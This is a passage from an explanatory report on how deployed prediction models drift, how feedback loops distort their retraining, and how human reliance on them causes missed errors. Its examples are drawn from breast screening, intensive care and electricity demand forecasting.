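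The published counts suggest that precision fell almost entirely because the base rate, P(y), fell. The score is a percentile ranking, so it always marks about the top tenth of patients as high-risk, and it caught 48 percent of the true cases both at the start and at the end. The base rate dropped from 3.8 to 3.0 percent, probably because people with milder illnesses stayed away from hospitals during the pandemic. If sensitivity had stayed exactly the same, this drop alone would have cut precision to about 14.4 percent. The drift still mattered, because the agency used the high-risk group to track how many such patients received palliative care, and that group now contained fewer patients who were truly at high risk.

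A model may perform steadily for years and then lose accuracy within weeks, so an annual review works much better for gradual wear than for a sudden change such as a pandemic.

### Comparing inputs

Operators can start looking for drift as soon as a model is in use, because they always have its inputs. They choose a baseline period when performance was good, divide each input into ranges, and compare the share of readings in each range with the recent share. One common summary is the population stability index:

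PSI = Σ (recent share − baseline share) × ln(recent share / baseline share)

The sum runs over all the ranges. For example, a company might compare this month's pump vibration readings with those from the year of its pilot.

| Vibration | Baseline share | Recent share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0.000 |
| High | 20% | 25% | 0.011 |
| Very high | 10% | 20% | 0.069 |
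| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.151 |

A common rule of thumb is that an index value below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 needs a closer look, and a higher value indicates a large change. The company should therefore investigate. The index cannot show whether the pumps are wearing out, in which case the model may be working perfectly, or whether a contractor has mounted the sensors differently.

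The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. With ten ranges, a large baseline and only 100 recent readings, the index averages about 0.09 even when nothing has changed. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports a similar dependence on sample size for X-ray images. Most of its experiments used 4,000 images to represent the periods before and after a change.

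### Watching outputs and waiting for outcomes

The next check is on the model's output, such as the share of patients it refers or pumps it flags. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers either, but it detects only changes that affect the output. A limit on each week's rate will catch a sudden jump. For slow changes, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* recommends a cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses from week to week. Suppose a clinic expects the model to refer 5 percent of patients, ignores the first half percentage point above that, and raises an alarm when the running total reaches 4 points. A steady rate of 6.5 percent, which would not look alarming in any single week, adds one point a week and sets off the alarm in the fourth week.

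The rate at which a model refers patients can be a misleading sign of whether it has degraded. Referrals rise when disease becomes more common, even if the model is working well. They can also stay the same when the model misses more cancers but flags more healthy people.

Only true outcomes show whether a model has become less accurate, and how soon they arrive depends on the task. A grid operator knows by tomorrow evening how far off today's forecast was. Outcomes for the veterans' model take 90 days. A full count of the cancers that a breast-screening model missed takes more than three years in the United Kingdom, where women are screened every three years. Some outcomes never arrive. If engineers open only the pumps that the model flags, nobody learns how many worn bearings it missed until they fail. Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome, which makes later data harder to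 interpret.

Errors accumulate while drift goes undetected. For example, a network of clinics might use a model to screen 4,000 women a week, of whom 24 have cancer. If an equipment change lowers the model's sensitivity from 90 to 85 percent, the model will miss about 1.2 more cancers each week, too few for any one clinic to notice, and about 62 more in a year. The extra misses continue even after somebody spots the problem because, as *When to Retrain* (2026) points out, the old model keeps making predictions while its replacement is in training.

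### Alarms without a loss of accuracy

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested whether input alarms, which come early, reliably predict the loss of accuracy that outcomes reveal late. They used two public models that look for disease in chest X-rays. Each model converts an image into a list of 1,024 numbers, h, and a final layer computes a score for each finding. The scores are Wh + b, where W and b are fixed weights. Any change δ to h for which Wδ = 0 leaves every score unchanged. Because there are far more numbers than scores, most of the possible directions of change have no effect on the output.

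Badea and colleagues made six changes of this kind. A drift monitor on a summary of the 1,024 internal numbers raised an alarm for all six, although the models' answers had not changed. A monitor on the scores raised none. The team then altered the images themselves in 30 ways, including blur, noise and lower resolution. The monitor on the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases, and the monitor on the scores did so in 52 percent.

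The average change in predicted probabilities best indicated how much less accurate those probabilities became. Signals from the models' internal numbers predicted this loss no better than assuming the average loss every time. But one of those internal signals did best for two other measures, including how well the models ranked sick patients above healthy ones, so no single alarm suits every purpose. The changes were artificial, and both models performed below the team's minimum standard on this set of X-rays before any drift, so the percentages may not carry over to a hospital, although the algebra does. An input alarm is a reason to investigate, and an organisation that treats each one as a failure will exhaust the people who have to respond.

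### Breast screening in Grampian and London

An early case from Scotland shows that a decision threshold can perform badly in a new setting. In 2023, researchers at the University of Aberdeen and the local health service, NHS Grampian, reported a test of Mia, a commercial breast-screening model, on mammograms from 55,916 women screened between 2016 and 2019. Some of the team worked for the developer, Kheiron, but academic staff analysed the outcomes. Mia gives each examination a score from 0 to 1, and Kheiron supplied the threshold for recall. All the images came from five X-ray units of the same make and model, on which Kheiron had not previously evaluated Mia.

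At the supplied threshold, Mia would have recalled almost half of the women. Kheiron then used part of the data to set new thresholds, and the team compared the results on the remaining 45,444 examinations.

| | Women recalled | Cancers flagged, out of 303 |
|---|---|---|
| Mia, supplied threshold | 48.3% | 298 |
| Mia, recalibrated thresholds | 13.0% | 277 |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 |

The model could still tell cancers from healthy tissue very well on this equipment, with an area under the curve of 0.95, and only its cut-off was wrong. Moving the cut-off would have spared about 16,000 women a recall, but the model would have missed 21 cancers that the original setting would have flagged. The recall rate would still have been 13 percent, well above the 9 percent that British screening standards accept for the programme as a whole, where two people read each examination and settle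 disagreements.

In the first attempt at recalibration, which used a single local threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate on four of the X-ray units rose about threefold, from 8 to 13 percent to 24 to 39 percent, at a different date on each unit. The team checked the image files and found that the jumps coincided with a software upgrade on the units, from version 1.7 to 1.8. Human readers carried on much as before, so the clinic's ordinary statistics would not have revealed the change. The solution was to set a separate threshold for each software version, but so few cancers were available from after the upgrade that Kheiron needed 35 extra cases to set the second one. No patient was harmed, because the study used old images. In live use, the clinic would have sent hundreds of healthy women for further tests after an upgrade made during a routine maintenance visit.

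Both the model and the X-ray software have since changed, but newer products have the same problem. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a Google model on 115,973 past examinations from five English screening services. The model detected 54 percent of all cancers that emerged over the next 39 months, compared with 44 percent for the first human reader. Kelly and colleagues, many of them from Google, then ran it at 12 sites in London from November 2023 to February 2024, where it read 9,266 new examinations without influencing any decision.

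The team had set the thresholds on images from about eight years earlier. After two weeks, the model's recall rate was 11.3 percent at one service, where the first human reader recalled 3.8 percent, and 12.3 percent at the other, where the first human reader recalled 5.3 percent. The target was a gap of no more than two percentage points. No follow-up results existed yet, so the team adjusted the thresholds using recall rates alone. One service then met the target, at 6.7 percent against 4.7. The other's rate fell only to 10.0 percent, still more than five points above its human reader.

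As in Scotland, the model remained good at ranking cases, with an area under the curve of 0.98 before and after the move to live data. Kelly and colleagues attribute the drift to human readers becoming more selective since 2016, a change in the mix of patients, and newer X-ray machines. In the older data, the model recalled 6.3 percent of women imaged on the Lorad Selenia and 10.9 percent of those imaged on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. The same change of machine caused problems for Mia, which Kheiron had calibrated on the Lorad Selenia, while Grampian used the Selenia Dimensions. The fact that two companies' products failed in the same way suggests a general weakness in how such models handle new imaging equipment, so a buyer would be unwise to treat the Scottish result as one supplier's mistake.

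Silent running gave the London services a chance to find the problem before it affected anyone, but it could not show much about accuracy because there were only 73 cancers in the whole period. One service had only 23, so a fall in sensitivity from 90 to 80 percent there would have meant about two more missed cases. Kelly and colleagues estimate that measuring sensitivity to within five percentage points requires 150 to 200 cancers.

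### Electricity demand during the 2020 lockdowns

Electricity forecasting has almost none of this delay, so it shows more clearly how error grows and how well different repairs work. When France locked down in March 2020, factories and offices closed and weekday demand began to resemble a Saturday's. The forecasting models at EDF, the main French electricity company, relied on the calendar, the weather and recent demand. Their average error is usually about 1 percent. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) reports that it rose to about 5 percent in the first weeks and that human experts had to correct the forecasts. The paper, by three EDF researchers, then compares ways of repairing the model on the same data.

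| Average forecast error | September 2019 to mid-March 2020 | First month of lockdown | Mid-April to early June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Model that adjusts itself continuously | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Same model, with the date of the break supplied | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Regular model with a correction from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Weighted mixture of forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

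The regular model kept predicting too much demand. The self-adjusting version, which updates its weights after each new observation, did better, and it was no worse than the regular model in normal times. It improved much more when the researchers entered the date of a break and set the model to drop its old assumptions faster. This information came from people, and the demand data would have revealed it only gradually.

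Italy had locked down a week before France, so Obst and colleagues also transferred the change in Italian demand to the French model. On the first two days, before any French lockdown data existed, this cut the typical error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. But Italian demand recovered sooner than French demand, and in the second period the corrected model's error was almost twice the uncorrected model's. Obst and colleagues consider this a minor issue because they intended the correction only as a temporary boost. In a busy control room, though, a temporary correction needs a set end date. The tests also used past data with actual rather than forecast temperatures, so live forecasts would have been somewhat less accurate.

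American grid operators responded similarly. *Market Performance and Planning Forum* (2020), a presentation from California's grid operator, CAISO, shows weekday demand 3.7 percent below expectation on average, and up to 12 percent below at some hours. CAISO retuned its models as conditions changed and improved day-ahead accuracy over the original model by 1.39 percent in March, 2.17 percent in April and 2.82 percent in May. The gain was 0.05 percent or less for the forecasts closest to real time, presumably because they start from the latest measured demand, which corrects their errors. New York's operator ran a separate "COVID model" alongside its production model and compared their errors (Alonge and Edelson, *Forecasting and Operation Challenges Under Coronavirus Conditions*, 2020). CAISO's *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* (2020) reports that California's demand was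 almost back to normal by July and that the reliability of the grid was not affected. Large forecast errors did not become a hazard there because operators noticed them within a day and still knew how to manage the system.

Rooftop solar causes a slower drift of the same type. In Queensland, its maximum output grew from about 1.5 gigawatts in 2018 to 5 gigawatts in 2025, according to WattClarity's *The long-term trend of forecast errors for daily peak demand in QLD*. Demand forecasts there have become very sensitive to passing cloud, because solar panels meet part of the demand from air conditioning and the grid has to meet it when the sun goes in. A model retrained only on recent demand would learn an average of clear and cloudy days. *Building data intelligence for short-term load forecasting with behind-the-meter PV* (Black, 2019) describes how New England's grid operator changed the training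 data instead. The operator estimated the region's solar output from about 10,000 reference systems, added that output back to past demand, and trained its models on the result. It then subtracted a separate solar forecast from the models' predictions. Operators can also use this method to estimate how much demand could return to the grid when snow covers the panels.

### Monitoring many sites

One service in Grampian had five X-ray units on two software versions at the same time. A national network with four machine types, three machine software versions and two model versions would have 24 combinations, each of which could need its own baseline and threshold. The mix of patients also varies. In Kelly and colleagues' older data, the first human reader recalled 11.8 percent of women at their first screening and 5.5 percent of women overall, so a week with many first-time attendees can look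 like drift.

Splitting the data finely enough to see a local fault leaves few cases in each group, but pooling the data hides the fault. If one of 50 equal-sized clinics goes from recalling 5 percent of women to 15 percent, the network's average moves only from 5.0 to 5.2 percent. Running a separate test for every site and input also produces many false alarms. With 200 sites, ten inputs and a 1 percent chance of a false alarm on each weekly test, the organisation would receive about 20 a week when nothing was wrong. It can require stronger evidence before each alarm, but then it will find real drift later.

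Central records of equipment changes can help a good deal here. The Grampian team explained its jumps by matching them with software versions recorded in the image files. If a network recorded each upgrade in advance, it could use a sensitive test on the affected machine on the day of the upgrade without accepting false alarms everywhere else.

### Recalibration, retraining and new errors

Recalibration changes how an organisation interprets a model's scores, usually by moving the decision threshold, without changing the model. It is quick to do and easy to reverse. It works when the model still ranks cases correctly, as in Grampian and London, but cannot help much when the model no longer does, as in the sepsis replica. Kelly and colleagues expect threshold changes to handle moderate drift, but think a substantial change in how machines produce images may require retraining.

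A new threshold can also be wrong. If disease has become more common, an operator who restores the old referral rate will make the model miss some of the additional cases. This nearly happened in London, where women in the second period had a higher rate of cancer than those in the first. The target there also depended on what the human readers did, so a change in their habits would move the model's threshold even if the number of cancers stayed the same.

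Retraining, which fits the model again on newer data, can deal with changes that no threshold can correct. It needs recent cases with known outcomes, and those are scarcest just after a sudden change. If the change is temporary, the new model learns conditions that will not last. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) notes that a detected change in the data does not necessarily mean that an update will help. In *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a case study of forecasting computer capacity for an industrial partner, retraining only after a drift alarm gave accuracy close to that of monthly retraining in most situations and took less time. For some series, however, monthly retraining was still better.

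Better average accuracy can hide new mistakes. The radiology news site AuntMinnieEurope reports a Norwegian comparison of two versions of Transpara, another breast-screening model, on 117,709 past examinations. The new version gave the highest risk score to 93.5 percent of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1 percent with the old one. But it gave 11 of the 737 cancers a lower score than the old version had, and for three of those, both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion. Among 200 cancers that appeared between screening rounds, 24 received lower scores and 23 higher ones. A clinic that gave low-scoring images less attention would benefit from this update overall, but it would also miss some cancers that the old version had flagged.

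A supplier's update can reach every site at once, so it makes sense to compare the old and new versions before switching. New York's grid operator could compare versions on live data because it could check each forecast against the true value within an hour. A screening programme would have to wait years for the same evidence unless it keeps a set of past examinations with known outcomes, as Norway had, and adds images from each new machine as they become available.

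## When using the tool changes its data

Retraining on recent records can repair a model after drift, but it can also ruin one that was working well. People usually act on a warning to prevent the harm it predicts. If they succeed, the records show a high-risk case in which nothing went wrong, and a model trained on those records will treat similar cases as safe.

### How a correct warning comes to look like a false alarm

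*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. A doctor who sees a high score gives the patient fluids and a steroid at once, and the patient's blood pressure holds. The hospital's database then contains a high score with no emergency after it. Staff who later compare predictions with outcomes will find fewer emergencies than the model predicted, and may conclude that it exaggerates the risk. This looks just like concept drift on a monitoring chart, but it is caused by using the tool, and the danger would return if staff stopped responding to its warnings.

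Suppose an electricity company has 1,000 transformers, 100 of which would fail within a year if left alone. Its model flags 80, all correctly, because their oil contains a lot of dissolved gas, a sign of overheating inside. The company replaces all 80 in time, but the other 20 fail without warning.

| | Without any replacements | In the company's records |
|---|---|---|
| Failures among the 80 flagged transformers | 80 | 0 |
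| Failures among the other 920 | 20 | 20 |
| Precision (share of flagged transformers that fail) | 100% | 0% |
| Sensitivity (share of failures that the model flagged) | 80% | 0% |

The model looks useless if judged by the records alone. Suppose the company now retrains it naively, as if the tool had never influenced those records. The only failures in the data are the 20 that the first model missed. Transformers with gassy oil appear never to fail, while about 2 percent of the others do, so the new model ranks the most dangerous transformers as the safest. If another 80 develop the same fault the next year, the company will leave them in place and they will fail. Those failures will enter the records, and the next retraining will bring back the original rule.

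Leaving the replaced transformers out of the training data would not help, because no examples of gassy oil would remain. Counting all the replaced transformers as failures works here only because the model made no false alarms. If 30 of the 80 had been sound, the new model would learn to make the same kind of mistake.

### Why a small pilot barely shows the effect

The distortion depends on how much harm the tool prevents across the records that the organisation uses for training. If the tool covers a share c of cases, staff act on a share a of its warnings, and their action prevents harm in a share e of those cases, then:

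recorded risk = true risk × (1 − c × a × e)

The table applies this to cases that would all end in failure if nobody intervened.

| Share of cases the tool covers | Recorded failures if staff prevent every one they can | Recorded failures if a = 80% and e = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 100% | 0% | 40% |

At 5 percent coverage, a model retrained on the whole company's records would hardly change. Records from the pilot sites alone would show the full distortion, but they would include so few cases that analysts could easily mistake it for chance.

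Wide deployment also removes the means of checking a risk score. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) points out that once everyone receives a score, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In the paper's example, a drug raises the risk of emergency admission to hospital. The first score reflects this risk, so doctors take patients off the drug. A later score, fitted to patients' original prescriptions and their eventual outcomes, then underestimates the drug's danger. This is a practical concern in Scotland, where a similar score was built from the records of about 4.8 million residents for use nationwide. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes that score and discusses how to update it safely once it is in use.

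### Performative prediction

The general theory comes from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution D, whatever model the organisation uses. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution that results when people act on a model with settings θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the penalty for that model's error on a case z, its performative risk is:

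PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

The settings θ appear twice because changing the model changes both its answers and the cases it has to answer. Retraining doesn't account for the second effect. It picks the settings that work best on data from the previous model, and deploying them produces different data. A model that retraining no longer changes is called performatively stable. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on such a model when the penalty function is suitably curved and a small change in the model has only a small effect on the data. Without those conditions, it may never settle.

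A model can be stable after repeated retraining and still be a bad one. In *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) imagine patients whose risk of harm is 50 percent untreated and 10 percent treated. Suppose doctors treat a share of these patients equal to the model's risk score. The first score is 50 percent, the correct risk without treatment, so doctors treat half the patients and 30 percent come to harm. Retraining on these outcomes lowers the score to 30 percent, so doctors treat fewer patients and harm rises to 38 percent. The next score is 38 percent, and after a few more rounds the score and the harm rate both settle near 36 percent. The predictions then match the records, but more patients come to harm than under the first score.

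Liley and colleagues show that if staff respond more strongly, the scores can swing between two values indefinitely, as the transformer model's did. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews techniques for reducing these swings, including one that penalises large changes between versions. These techniques make updates less erratic, but a steady score can still understate the risk.

### When good accuracy hides harm

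The opposite loop occurs when staff withhold help because a model predicts a poor outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that reserves an artificial lung machine for patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. The model predicts a 9 percent chance for patients with a previous stem-cell transplant. The hospital refuses them the machine, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. Even if the machines improve enough to save such patients, the hospital's records will never contain the evidence, because none of these patients are given the machine.

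Accuracy checks would not reveal this harm, because the prediction came true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that the area under the curve can stay the same or rise after deployment while a group of patients does worse. If staff begin treating high-risk patients who previously went untreated, a fall in this measure indicates benefit and a rise indicates harm. The proof covers a simple case with one yes-or-no patient feature and an unchanged mix of patients, so it is not a general rule for reading monitoring charts. It does show that interpreting such a chart requires knowing how staff responded to the predictions. The paper also shows that if a model's probabilities match outcomes both before and after deployment, the model has not changed those outcomes and so was no use for making decisions.

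### Simulated hospitals

Vaid and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, estimated the size of the problem using 130,000 real intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They simulated doctors acting on a model's warnings, varying how consistently the doctors followed them and how well the treatments worked, and then trained or retrained models on the altered records. In the first two scenarios, they held sensitivity at 90 percent and measured the loss of specificity, meaning more false alarms.

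| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | Specificity falls by 9 to 39 percent |
| A hospital builds a model that predicts death after it has started using one for kidney injury | Specificity is 8 to 15 percent lower |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each cuts the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 percent |

On a unit where 900 of 1,000 patients survive, a fall in specificity from 80 to 60 percent would raise the number of false alarms from 180 to 360. The losses vary widely because they depend on how often doctors follow the advice and how well the treatment works, which hospitals seldom know in advance. No updating method worked in every case. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid says the findings apply equally outside health care. The mechanism applies elsewhere,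 but a utility could not assume losses of the same size.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* reports another experiment on hospital data, in which repeated updates increased false positives while the area under the curve looked stable. Retraining on the full history was more robust than retraining on only recent data. However, the older records, while less affected by the tool, are more likely to be out of date.

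### Models that act on one another's data

The second and third scenarios show that a model can become less accurate even if nobody acts on its own predictions. When doctors respond to the kidney model, fewer patients with early signs of kidney trouble die, so those signs become less useful for predicting death. The team responsible for the mortality model may not know that the kidney model exists.

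*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) explores a related problem in a hypothetical future smart grid. Automated traders read news and forecasts and buy power when the signals look favourable. A forecast about renewable supply prompts several of them to buy at once, and the price rises slightly. Other programs that follow price trends then buy too, and trade press coverage of the rise prompts more buying. The price moves away from the cost of generation until a power-station outage or a wave of selling brings it down.

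A pilot trial could easily miss a tool's effect on its own data. One program that buys 5 megawatt-hours has little effect on the price, but 200 programs responding to the same signal would buy 1,000 megawatt-hours, which could move it. A forecasting model retrained on the resulting prices could then wrongly treat the programs' behaviour as a lasting feature of the market. Darius and colleagues list a similar risk, that AI systems that supply one another's training data will all get worse over time.

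The trading part of the scenario is plausible, since researchers have observed herding in oil markets during crises. The idea that unstable prices would lead to blackouts is much more speculative. It assumes AI agents at every level of the grid, but human operators still run the control rooms. Traders who bet against the trend would also dampen some of the price swings.

### Recording what staff did

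Organisations do not always plan for these effects. *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, a systematic review, found signs that models in clinical use often lack an updating strategy. The simplest first step is to record each score, whether anyone saw it, and what they did next. Vaid and colleagues conclude that such records may be necessary to keep predictive models viable.

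Records alone are rarely enough to separate a tool's effect from other causes. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that a doctor may have prescribed a drug because of the score, the patient's symptoms, or both. They also warn against using untreated high-scoring patients as a comparison group, since doctors usually had a reason for not treating them. Equipment operators have an advantage because they can open a transformer after replacing it and record how close it was to failing, while a hospital has no such test for an emergency that never happened.

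Statistical methods can sometimes estimate the missing outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen with or without a particular treatment. These models need detailed treatment records and assume that the data include everything important that influenced the decision. They also need similar cases that staff handled differently. If a hospital phones every patient whose risk score exceeds 10, it has no patients above that score who went without a call to compare them with.

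### Holding back some predictions

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a random group of cases that receive no score and ordinary care. The organisation trains the next model only on them. A larger group produces a better model but leaves more people without its help. Let N be the total number of people and n the number held out, and count only costs above those of a perfect score. Each person without a score costs k. If the cost for each person with a score falls as a/n, and n is small compared with N, then:

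total cost ≈ k × n + a × N/n, which is lowest when n = √(a × N/k)

The best holdout size therefore grows only with the square root of the population. If a service for 100,000 people needs to hold out 1,000, or 1 percent, a similar service for 10 million needs to hold out 10,000, or 0.1 percent. In this respect, wide deployment makes the problem easier. The calculation assumes that staff do not apply what they have learned from the scores to people in the holdout. Assigning whole teams or sites to one group or the other would reduce the risk that they do.

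Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues admit that holdouts look ethically doubtful, but argue that without them everybody gets a worse score. Their argument is persuasive for tooth decay, one of their examples, where a missed prediction does little damage and ordinary care is often adequate. They accept that it fails where leaving even one person without a score would be unacceptable. For example, a gas company could not withhold leak warnings from a random sample of homes to improve next year's model.

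### Limited randomisation

When the evidence for a response to a warning is uncertain, randomising that response is easier to justify than hiding the warning. Michigan Medicine, a university hospital system, randomised the phone calls it was already making to discharged patients to prevent readmission. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) used data on 1,518 patients from the trial to compare Epic's readmission model with the simpler score the hospital was using. An ethics board classed the trial as quality improvement and waived consent. Randomising the calls, rather than pausing them all, also let the hospital keep its calling team at work.

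Only the patients who received no call provided direct evidence of outcomes without one. Using their data alone, the hospital would have needed a trial of more than 1,000 people for an 80 percent chance of detecting the Epic model's modest advantage. Chen and colleagues reduced that number to 200 by reweighting the other patients' data to estimate their outcomes without a call. The smaller trial depends on good estimates of the calls' effects, which are hard to get from so few people. The trial provides useful evidence from a working hospital, but it tested ways of evaluating models and did not examine what happens after retraining.

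Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning the predictions themselves at random, before deployment, to find out whether they affect outcomes. In the simplest case, the number of cases needed in each group is:

n = 3.84 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average of the two groups' outcome rates and d is the difference between them. If a warning lowers the rate of harm from 10 to 8 percent, n is about 1,570. About half of trials that size would miss the effect, because the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance. An 80 percent chance of detecting it requires roughly twice as many cases. Most pilots would be too small. Random predictions would also include false reassurance about dangerous cases, which rules the method out for many safety warnings.

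*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) avoids withholding anything by comparing cases just above the decision threshold with nearly identical ones just below it. This works well when staff follow the threshold strictly, but it measures the benefit only for borderline cases. The evidence for using it with models that keep updating comes from simulations. *Just Trial Once* (2025) proposes using one randomised trial to put bounds on the likely effect of later versions, so that organisations need not repeat the trial after every update. It also relies on a simulation, and checking its assumptions requires a trial that includes at least two models of different quality.

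## How operators come to rely on the tool

Over months of using a model, staff learn when it is usually right, stop making some of their old checks and get less practice at the work it does for them. Much of this is sensible, since a grid operator who recalculated every demand forecast by hand would gain little on an ordinary day and have less time for real problems.

Reliance is justified when the tool is more likely than the person to be right about the case at hand and no available evidence contradicts it. A grid operator over-relies on the tool if they accept its usual forecast of electricity demand on the first morning of a lockdown, when the factories have already closed. Under-use means ignoring advice that would have helped. Even justified reliance can cause loss of skill, which is a decline in what people can do without the tool.

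Under-use gets less attention, but it can waste much of a good tool's benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little, though they may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Distrust can also be reasonable. If eleven of every twelve alarms are false, as in the earlier pump example, engineers have good reason to take the next one less seriously.

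### Why rare errors are hard to catch

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. She noted that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The skills needed to take over also fade without use, and operators often need them when the process is behaving most strangely.

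Later experiments showed that reliability can make people less watchful. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh asked people to fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored its engines. The participants missed many more of the system's failures when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. They did much better when monitoring was their only task. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that such complacency affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. The engineer Mica Endsley uses the term "automation conundrum" to describe how overseers become less prepared to take control as automation becomes more reliable.

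In *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a review for Norway's offshore safety regulator, Markussen, van der Meulen and colleagues (2024) apply this research to AI. They warn that operators who mostly accept a system's proposals can become "button pushers", no longer able to monitor the system adequately or serve as an independent safety barrier.

People who read medical scans also miss a larger share of cancers when the disease is rarer, Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025). *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares ordinary screening with a test that used the same 758 examinations, half of which showed cancer. Readers had found 61 percent of the cancers in ordinary screening, while radiologists in the study found 81 percent. The study radiologists also raised many more false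 alarms, correctly clearing 67 percent of the cancer-free examinations, compared with 98 percent in ordinary screening. Some of the difference may arise because a false alarm in a study harms nobody.

The more accurate a model is, the less often its operators see it make a mistake. In the invented clinic described earlier, the model referred 1,000 of 10,000 patients and found 54 of the 60 cancers. The other 9,000 images contained six cancers, or one in 1,500. A radiologist who checked 50 of these images a day would come across a missed cancer about once every 30 working days. If a better model missed only three, that would happen about once every 60 working days.

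### The joint miss calculation

The chance that a dangerous case passes both the model and a human check is:

joint miss rate = P(model misses) × P(person misses, given that the model misses)

Suppose the model misses 5 percent of cases and the person misses 10 percent. If their errors are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. If reliance on the model raises the person's miss rate to 60 percent for the cases the model misses, the joint rate is 3 percent, six times as high. The person's overall accuracy might hardly change, because the model misses so few cases.

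In a screening network with 1,250 cancers a year, about 6 would get past both the model and the human reviewer if their errors were independent, and about 37 if the reviewer relied too much on the model. A reviewer working alone would miss 125, so using the model is still much safer. The danger is that managers believe the 0.5 percent joint miss rate, which assumes independence, and remove other safeguards because of it. A better model may also help less than they expect. If it misses half as many cancers but reviewers become twice as likely to overlook those it misses, the joint miss rate stays the same.

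The 60 percent figure is close to the result of at least one experiment. Adnan Taib and colleagues asked ten British breast-screening readers to examine 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that the AI had missed cancer in 14 of them. Sánchez reports that the readers' median sensitivity for the cancers the AI missed was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with AI, so their miss rate rose from 29 to 61 percent. Combining these rates with a model that misses 5 percent gives the following results.

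| | Person's miss rate when the model misses | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, as assumed above | 10% | 0.5% |
| Readers in the experiment, without AI | 29% | 1.5% |
| Same readers, with AI | 61% | 3.1% |

The middle row shows that people and models can miss the same cases even when nobody relies on the model, presumably because some cancers are hard for both to see. Markussen and colleagues note that bad sensor readings can also mislead both the software and the operator. An organisation therefore cannot estimate how often both will miss a case by multiplying the person's average miss rate by the model's.

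The formula also assumes that the person accepts every correct warning. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, AI acted as the first reader, and the human second reader missed 45 cancers. The AI had also missed 32 of these, but it had flagged the other 13 and the human dismissed them. A full calculation would have to add these 13 cases of under-use.

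### Experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on misleading AI advice, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports the share of mammograms the radiologists classified correctly.

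| Radiologists' experience | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did badly when the advice was wrong. Comparing accuracy with correct and incorrect suggestions somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions presumably made the radiologists more accurate than they would have been unaided. Sánchez describes another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to AI or to a human expert, so the effect is not specific to machines.

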